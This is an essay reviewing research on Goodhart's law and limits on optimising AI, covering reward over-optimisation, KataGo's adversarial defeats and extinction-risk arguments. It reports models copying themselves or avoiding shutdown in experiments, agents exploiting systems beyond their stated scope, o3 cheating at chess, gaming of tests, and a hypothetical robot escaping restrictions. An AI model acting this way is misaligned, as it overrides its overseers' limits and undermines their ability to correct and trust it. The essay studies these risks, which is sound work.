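In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) combine the limits on objectives and on training into one argument for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI. They begin with training, where people in machine learning often assume that a trained model maximises or minimises whatever its developers specified. Maier and colleagues call this the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* and argue that it is almost always false.

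Let a model's loss be its average error over all the situations it will meet in use, so that lower is better. The trained model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

The *approximation error* arises because a network of a given size can't represent every possible rule. The *estimation error* arises because developers have only a finite sample of situations, and the model that fits the sample best is usually not the best one in use. The *optimisation error* arises because training doesn't find even the model that fits the sample best. Some invented figures show how the errors combine:

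| Model | Loss in use |
|---|---|
| Best of all possible models | 1.0 |
| Best model that the network can represent | 1.2 |
| Model that fits the training data best | 2.0 |
| Model that training produces | 1.6 |

Here the approximation error is 0.2, the estimation error is 0.8 and the optimisation error is −0.4, for a total of 0.6. The optimisation error can be negative because a model that fits its training data as closely as possible often fits chance patterns in the data too, so a shorter training run can produce a model that does better in use. Maier and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that none of the three errors can be negative, but their conclusion still holds. The total can't be negative, because no model beats the best possible one, and it will almost never be exactly zero.

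This conclusion is weak, though, because the assumption fails whether a model is wrong once in a billion cases or half the time.

A finite sample may not determine what a system is supposed to learn, so the estimation error can do more than make the system slightly worse. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image model that associates insects with foliage, the same kind of shortcut as recognising cows by the grass around them. More data never rules out every wrong rule, but developers can rule out particular ones. Varying the coin's position slightly was enough to stop the CoinRun agents from running past it, but someone first had to think of moving the coin.

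### Why the objective is never complete

Maier and colleagues then argue that even if training worked perfectly, the objective would still be wrong, because people's preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many unusual cases undecided. People also disagree about what honesty or fairness requires. Training a reward model on human comparisons doesn't solve this, because the reward model is itself a trained system with all the errors just described.

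This is convincing for a general-purpose assistant but much less so for a system with one well-defined job. The rules of Go specify almost everything a designer wants from a Go program. An incomplete objective may also be good enough. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a proxy with a known correlation to the true reward guarantees some improvement if the system gains enough on the proxy while staying close to its old behaviour.

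Maier and colleagues add that even one person's preferences are seldom consistent. Someone may prefer a quiet flat to a large one, a large one to a cheap one, and a cheap one to a quiet one, and no numerical score can reproduce all three choices. This makes specification harder, but it also complicates their next step, which relies on theorems that compare the proxy with a definite true value. If no such value exists, it isn't clear what it means for the true value to fall. They could probably fix this by considering only outcomes that almost everyone would reject, such as permanently losing control of AI systems.

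### Is harm the default?

The theorems come from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and from Majka and El-Mhamdi. Maier and colleagues apply them to whole trained models by treating training as if it selected the models with the highest proxy scores. Under that assumption, whether harder selection stays useful or becomes harmful depends largely on whether the true value or the proxy's error has the heavier tail. They acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

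Developers can't write down the true value of a general-purpose system, so they can't measure the tail of the error. Maier and colleagues infer from this that nobody can tell in advance which case applies. They describe the gaps in real systems as "indistinguishable" from gaps that lead to failure under strong optimisation, and call the harmful case a plausible default.

But if nobody can tell real gaps from harmless ones, that is a reason for caution, and it doesn't justify assuming by default that a gap is either real or harmless.

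Maier and colleagues give a further reason. A proxy for human preferences leaves many things out, and the error can grow along any of these dimensions, so they think it unlikely that the error has a thinner tail than the true value. However, the number of dimensions doesn't determine how thick the tail is. If the total error is the sum of 100 independent errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, it reaches 50 only about three times in ten million, and its tail is roughly as thin as a normal distribution's. But if even one of the 100 errors followed a power law, it would account for nearly all the extreme totals.

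The risk of harm therefore depends on whether something the proxy leaves out can go extremely wrong while the score stays high. This is quite plausible for an agent that acts in the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes a case in which a neglected attribute can get worse without limit. This is a better argument for expecting harm than the argument from ignorance, but it depends on the system and what it can affect. For example, a chatbot that only corrects spelling probably could not do unlimited damage.

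The experimental results are mixed. The gold score eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but Karwowski and colleagues saw a fall in only about a fifth of theirs, and Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy-tailed errors in two reward models. Over-optimisation is therefore common in some settings, but these results don't show that developers should expect it from every general-purpose system.

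### Where would the limit go?

Since nobody can locate the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, Maier and colleagues suggest that developers stay short of it, either by ending training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent. But a developer who has no idea where the harmful point is can't know whether a given limit is too strict or too loose. Karwowski and colleagues' rule for stopping early avoids this difficulty only because it assumes an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

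Developers could instead look for the harmful point during optimisation, by having people check samples of the system's work. Maier and colleagues think this would be too late for a capable agent because of *instrumental convergence*. This is the idea that some subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Human control tends to limit how well such an agent can score, so optimisation would favour agents that resist that control. They argue that developers can't reliably train this away, because a ban on seeking power is also hard to specify and training might not instil it. They cite controlled experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or avoid being shut down.

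However, training that can't reliably produce good behaviour may still make bad behaviour much rarer. The argument also applies only to systems that can act on their own situation. KataGo gains nothing from resisting a shutdown, because the only actions in its environment are moves on a board. Maier and colleagues themselves cite critics who dispute that instrumental convergence is inevitable.

The case for a limit doesn't depend on harm being the default. Suppose another round of training is worth 1 point and has a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000 points. The expected loss is 10 points, so the developer should stop, even though harm is very unlikely. This argument is sounder, but it requires a justified estimate of the probability of harm, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* doesn't provide.

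### Does Go show that deep learning lacks a concept?

The best-known evidence for the third claim is KataGo's defeats. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *David beats Go-liath* after Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it. Marcus had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or relied partly on huge amounts of data. In his view, Pelrine's wins show that we can never be sure such systems can extend what they know to new circumstances. He concludes that the "deep" in deep learning refers to a network's layers and doesn't entail "conceptual depth".

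Marcus is right that the word "deep" proves nothing, and Pelrine's wins show that a system with an excellent record can still have a basic gap. But being unable to guarantee that a system will generalise is different from knowing that it lacks concepts. Nobody can guarantee how a human expert will cope with a completely new situation either. Marcus also doesn't say which concept is missing or how to test for it.

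The missing concepts are probably *liberties* and *living groups*. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* presents the attack as interesting mainly for what it suggests about how networks learn concepts, since these two are fundamental to Go. People who know the concepts can apply them to a ring of stones at once. KataGo needed special training on rings and still lost to attacks that used new kinds of ring, which suggests that what it learned was narrower than the human concept.

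Two explanations remain. Networks of this kind may be unable to learn the general concept, or self-play may produce too few positions that require it. David Wu's account of double counting supports the second explanation, because a simple method of counting liberties works in almost every position that comes up. Training on rings did help, and the failure of Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer shows only that changing the type of network isn't enough. We would need to see networks keep failing after plenty of training on many different rings to conclude that deep learning can't learn the concept.

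Bram Cohen, the programmer who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, gives a more specific explanation in *The weakness of AI Go programs*. He argues that ordinary software is extremely good at logic and has no intuition, while neural networks are the reverse. A Go program uses search to work out the tactics and a network to judge the position, but in his view nothing connects the two. A person works out a local fight and then changes their judgement of the whole board, but the program's network can't use a local calculation in this way.

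If a ring of stones has ten separate liberties, the opponent can fill them in 10! orders, or about 3.6 million, and the ring dies in every one if nobody interferes. A person only has to count the ten liberties, but a search that treats each order as a separate line of play has far more to do. It may never examine those lines, because the network rates the ring as safe.

Husna and Müller's exact solver provides some independent support for this. It combines local calculations much as Cohen recommends and finds wins that KataGo misses, though only in endgames already divided into separate areas.

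Cohen goes too far in treating search and network as completely separate. During training, KataGo's network learns from the moves the search chooses, so tactics do influence its judgement, though not during a game. His explanation of the gift attack also seems doubtful. He suggests that the network lacks good access to earlier positions, but it does receive the moves forbidden by superko as input and seems not to have learned to use them.

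Cohen accepts that developers may be able to block the human attacks. He expects a system with a better bridge to play much better while using far less computing power.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was part of the team that found the attack. In Russell (2023), *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he told a US Senate subcommittee that the superhuman performance of deep learning systems "may sometimes be illusory" because they may fail to generalise to situations different from their training data. He didn't name a missing concept. His testimony is more careful than TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*, which paraphrases him as saying that such systems can't think for themselves. But it does overstate one detail, since it describes the winner as an "average" player, and Pelrine is a strong amateur.

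Russell also told the senators that ChatGPT might not be using a coherent internal model of the world to answer questions. It had said that an elephant is bigger than a cat, then that neither is bigger. He called this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns a system from 2022. Studies of the internals of smaller networks are better evidence, but their results are mixed. Othello-GPT represents the state of the board internally and uses that representation to choose moves, whereas the taxi model trained on shortest routes gave nearly perfect directions without a good map of the city.

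Tseng, Pelrine, Russell and colleagues concluded in a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML that superhuman performance and planning are not enough for robustness. The Go results do not support a much stronger conclusion.

### Reasons to doubt a general limit

The theorems about hackable rewards and exploitable world models are weaker evidence for a general limit than they may seem, because the reversal they guarantee may be tiny and the system may never encounter it. Maier and colleagues avoid this weakness by using theorems about the tails of errors, which describe falls in true value, but they have to guess what those tails look like.

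The large differences between models also count against a general limit. On Gray Swan's scenarios, the rate of gaming ranged from under 1% for an OpenAI model to over 60% for a Google one. All developers face the limits of finite data and formal objectives, so if these were the main cause of gaming, we would expect the rates to be closer together. The spread suggests that training choices matter a great deal. Some gaming may be unavoidable, but most current models evidently game well above the minimum rate, at least on scenarios of this kind.

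Language models also weaken the claim that people can't convey what they want. DeepMind's arm learned about stacking only from its reward. A language model is trained on a vast amount of text in which people use words such as "stack", "harm" and "cheat", so a developer can often explain a task in ordinary language, without defining harm in terms of physics, and rely on the model to fill in what was left out.

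But a system that knows what people meant may not act on it. The economist Daron Acemoglu quotes an example in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026). During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that the exploit was "outside intended scope". They then wrote that the task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same, and carried on. Maier and colleagues cite a similar experiment, in which developers told reasoning models to beat a chess program. Models such as OpenAI's o3 often exploited flaws in the software once they inferred that they couldn't win by playing legally.

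The Hugging Face agents correctly described the limit before they crossed it, so stating it more clearly would probably not have stopped them, though written reasoning doesn't always reveal why a model acted as it did. Training determines how much weight a model gives to an instruction, and it can reward finishing the task more strongly than respecting the task's limits.

People and institutions game their measures too, as Goodhart's banks did. Acemoglu makes a similar comparison with social media companies, which pursued fast growth and a few narrow measures and did great harm to society. If an incomplete objective always led to catastrophe under pressure, companies that maximise profit would probably have caused one long ago. Competitors, laws and employees who refuse to take part all limit the damage. This is only partly reassuring, because those checks work at human speed, and Zhuang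 and Hadfield-Menell showed that a faster system needs correction more often.

### A law that simple models can't show

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the most extreme version of the claim that no objective is good enough. Their *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* is the hypothesis that almost any goal people might specify would wipe out humanity if a system pursued it to the extreme. They ask which formal models could help determine whether the hypothesis is true, but take no position on it themselves.

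They set out a typical argument for the law in four steps:

1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. A system with a wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Enough disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. The system may also remove people earlier to stop them from interfering.
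4. Restrictions on the system's actions fail if it is powerful enough.

To illustrate the last step, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a bystander to act for it, upload a copy of itself over the wireless network, or rub out the chalk. It might also find a method nobody had foreseen.

A formal model can test this argument only if the things the argument mentions can happen in it. Kovarik and colleagues therefore derive one condition from each step:

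| What the model must contain | An environment without it |
|---|---|
| Human values that aren't simple labels | A toy world with two actions called "help" and "harm" |
| Objects that the system can modify or dismantle | Gather Town, a virtual conference space full of inert objects |
| Outcomes that represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| Some way around the restrictions | A model of Earth inside *Minecraft* |

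The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality. For a proof, experts must be able to find strategies that are close to the best and show rigorously that they are. They can do this for simple decision problems and some forms of poker, but not for the real world. Each of the other conditions makes a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too complicated for proofs.

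In the model of a recommendation system with four valued attributes, the designers harm users by leaving out diversity and well-being. Someone who can see the whole model can easily fix this by telling the system to make the lowest attribute as high as possible. All four attributes then end up at 5, for a true utility of 20, the highest that the model allows. Simpler models like this one leave out the difficulty that, in reality, no one has the complete list of attributes.

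Experiment is the alternative to proof, but direct evidence might require building a system that could cause the harm. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods.

If Kovarik and colleagues are right, the absence of a proof that AI is dangerous is little evidence that it is safe. But the absence of evidence doesn't support the law either, and a hypothesis is very hard to test when neither proofs nor safe experiments can address it. The words "to the extreme" make it even harder to test, because a defender of the law can always reply that a well-behaved system wasn't optimising hard enough. A version with a stated threshold for dangerous optimisation would be easier to refute, but Kovarik and colleagues don't attempt one.

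They may also be too pessimistic about testing. They say themselves that a model too complicated for proofs can still be useful for experiments, and researchers could study the steps of the argument separately, for example by testing whether agents with wrong goals tend to disrupt a simulated world, or how often agents get around restrictions. Such tests wouldn't prove the law, but they could show that a step in the argument is weak.

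### Acemoglu's case for narrower systems

Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2024, blames recent incidents on how developers train AI rather than on AI becoming too intelligent to control. Developers use reinforcement learning to optimise for user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores, which rewards cheating, flattery and overconfidence. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and compares the models to a fast car with faulty steering and brakes.

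He suspects that the race for general intelligence makes this worse. Each time developers train a model for coding, law or mathematics, they adjust the whole network, which may distort its behaviour elsewhere in ways that nobody can foresee. He would prefer applications with narrow tasks, and simpler measures that are calibrated to each task and harder to game. He admits that the models are too opaque for anyone to know whether this explanation is correct.

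The "Hacker Opus" experiment gives his view some support, since the habit of gaming spread from badly made tests to other graded tasks. But it didn't spread to ordinary behaviour. OpenAI's low gaming rate is also some evidence against his view, because it came from one of the most capable general-purpose models.

His advice about simpler measures could easily backfire, because a simpler measure is easier for people to inspect but leaves more out. The height of a brick is a very simple measure, which is partly why the arm could raise the brick's height without grasping it.

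Narrow systems have the gap too. KataGo only plays Go, which has exact rules, and it still has a serious blind spot. But narrowness limits the damage. A Go program that fails loses a game, and a legal assistant without access to other computers couldn't break into one, however badly its developers chose the measures of its performance. This seems to be the best reason to follow Acemoglu's advice, and it holds even if he is wrong about why the models misbehave.

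### Predictions for the next models

If Maier and colleagues are right, developers who keep optimising general-purpose agents will eventually get worse results by any fair standard, and agents that are better at resisting correction. Their argument doesn't establish how much optimisation this would take, so it would still be compatible with a well-behaved next model.

Marcus's view implies that new models will keep failing in situations that people find easy but were rare in training, even after developers have fixed the known examples. Cohen predicts more specifically that a Go program which lets local calculation change its overall judgement will beat today's programs while using much less computing power.

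If training choices explain most of the gap, gaming rates should keep differing between equally capable models. They should also fall wherever developers repair their training tasks, without much loss of ability. Acemoglu expects general-purpose models to malfunction more as people demand more of them, and narrow applications to cause fewer problems.

Kovarik and colleagues define a law that covers only optimisation taken to an extreme that real systems may never reach, so it cannot be used to make predictions about the next models.
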